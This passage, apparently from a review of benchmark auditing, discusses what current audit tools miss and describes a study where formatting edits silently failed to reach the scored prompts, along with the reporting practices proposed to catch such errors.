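Recent audit tools mostly check for broken tasks. The definition check in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) covers wrong reference answers, faulty scoring, unclear instructions and problems with the test environment. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) also covers tasks that stop working because a software package or web page has changed. A benchmark with lazy negatives could pass all these checks, since its labels and scoring can be correct. Voznyuk and Grabovoy want builders to publish the surface baseline's score and each feature's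 AUROC with the data, which is closer to what detection benchmarks need.

An audit can go wrong without any sign in the reported numbers. Li and colleagues edited benchmark questions to test whether formatting affected two language models. Their code changed the style of the option labels, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the change. On two benchmarks, none of these edits changed the scored prompt. A check against a different part of the code had put the share of edits with no effect at only 0.2% and 1.8%. Anyone reading only the results would have concluded that formatting didn't affect the models.

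Li and colleagues therefore propose that auditors report how many edits reached the scored input, how many answers the scoring program could read, and an uncertainty estimate that treats each original item and its edited version as a pair. They also recommend inspecting the raw scores after every repair, because they introduced one of their own errors while fixing another. Their evidence comes from two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that these errors occur but not how common they are.
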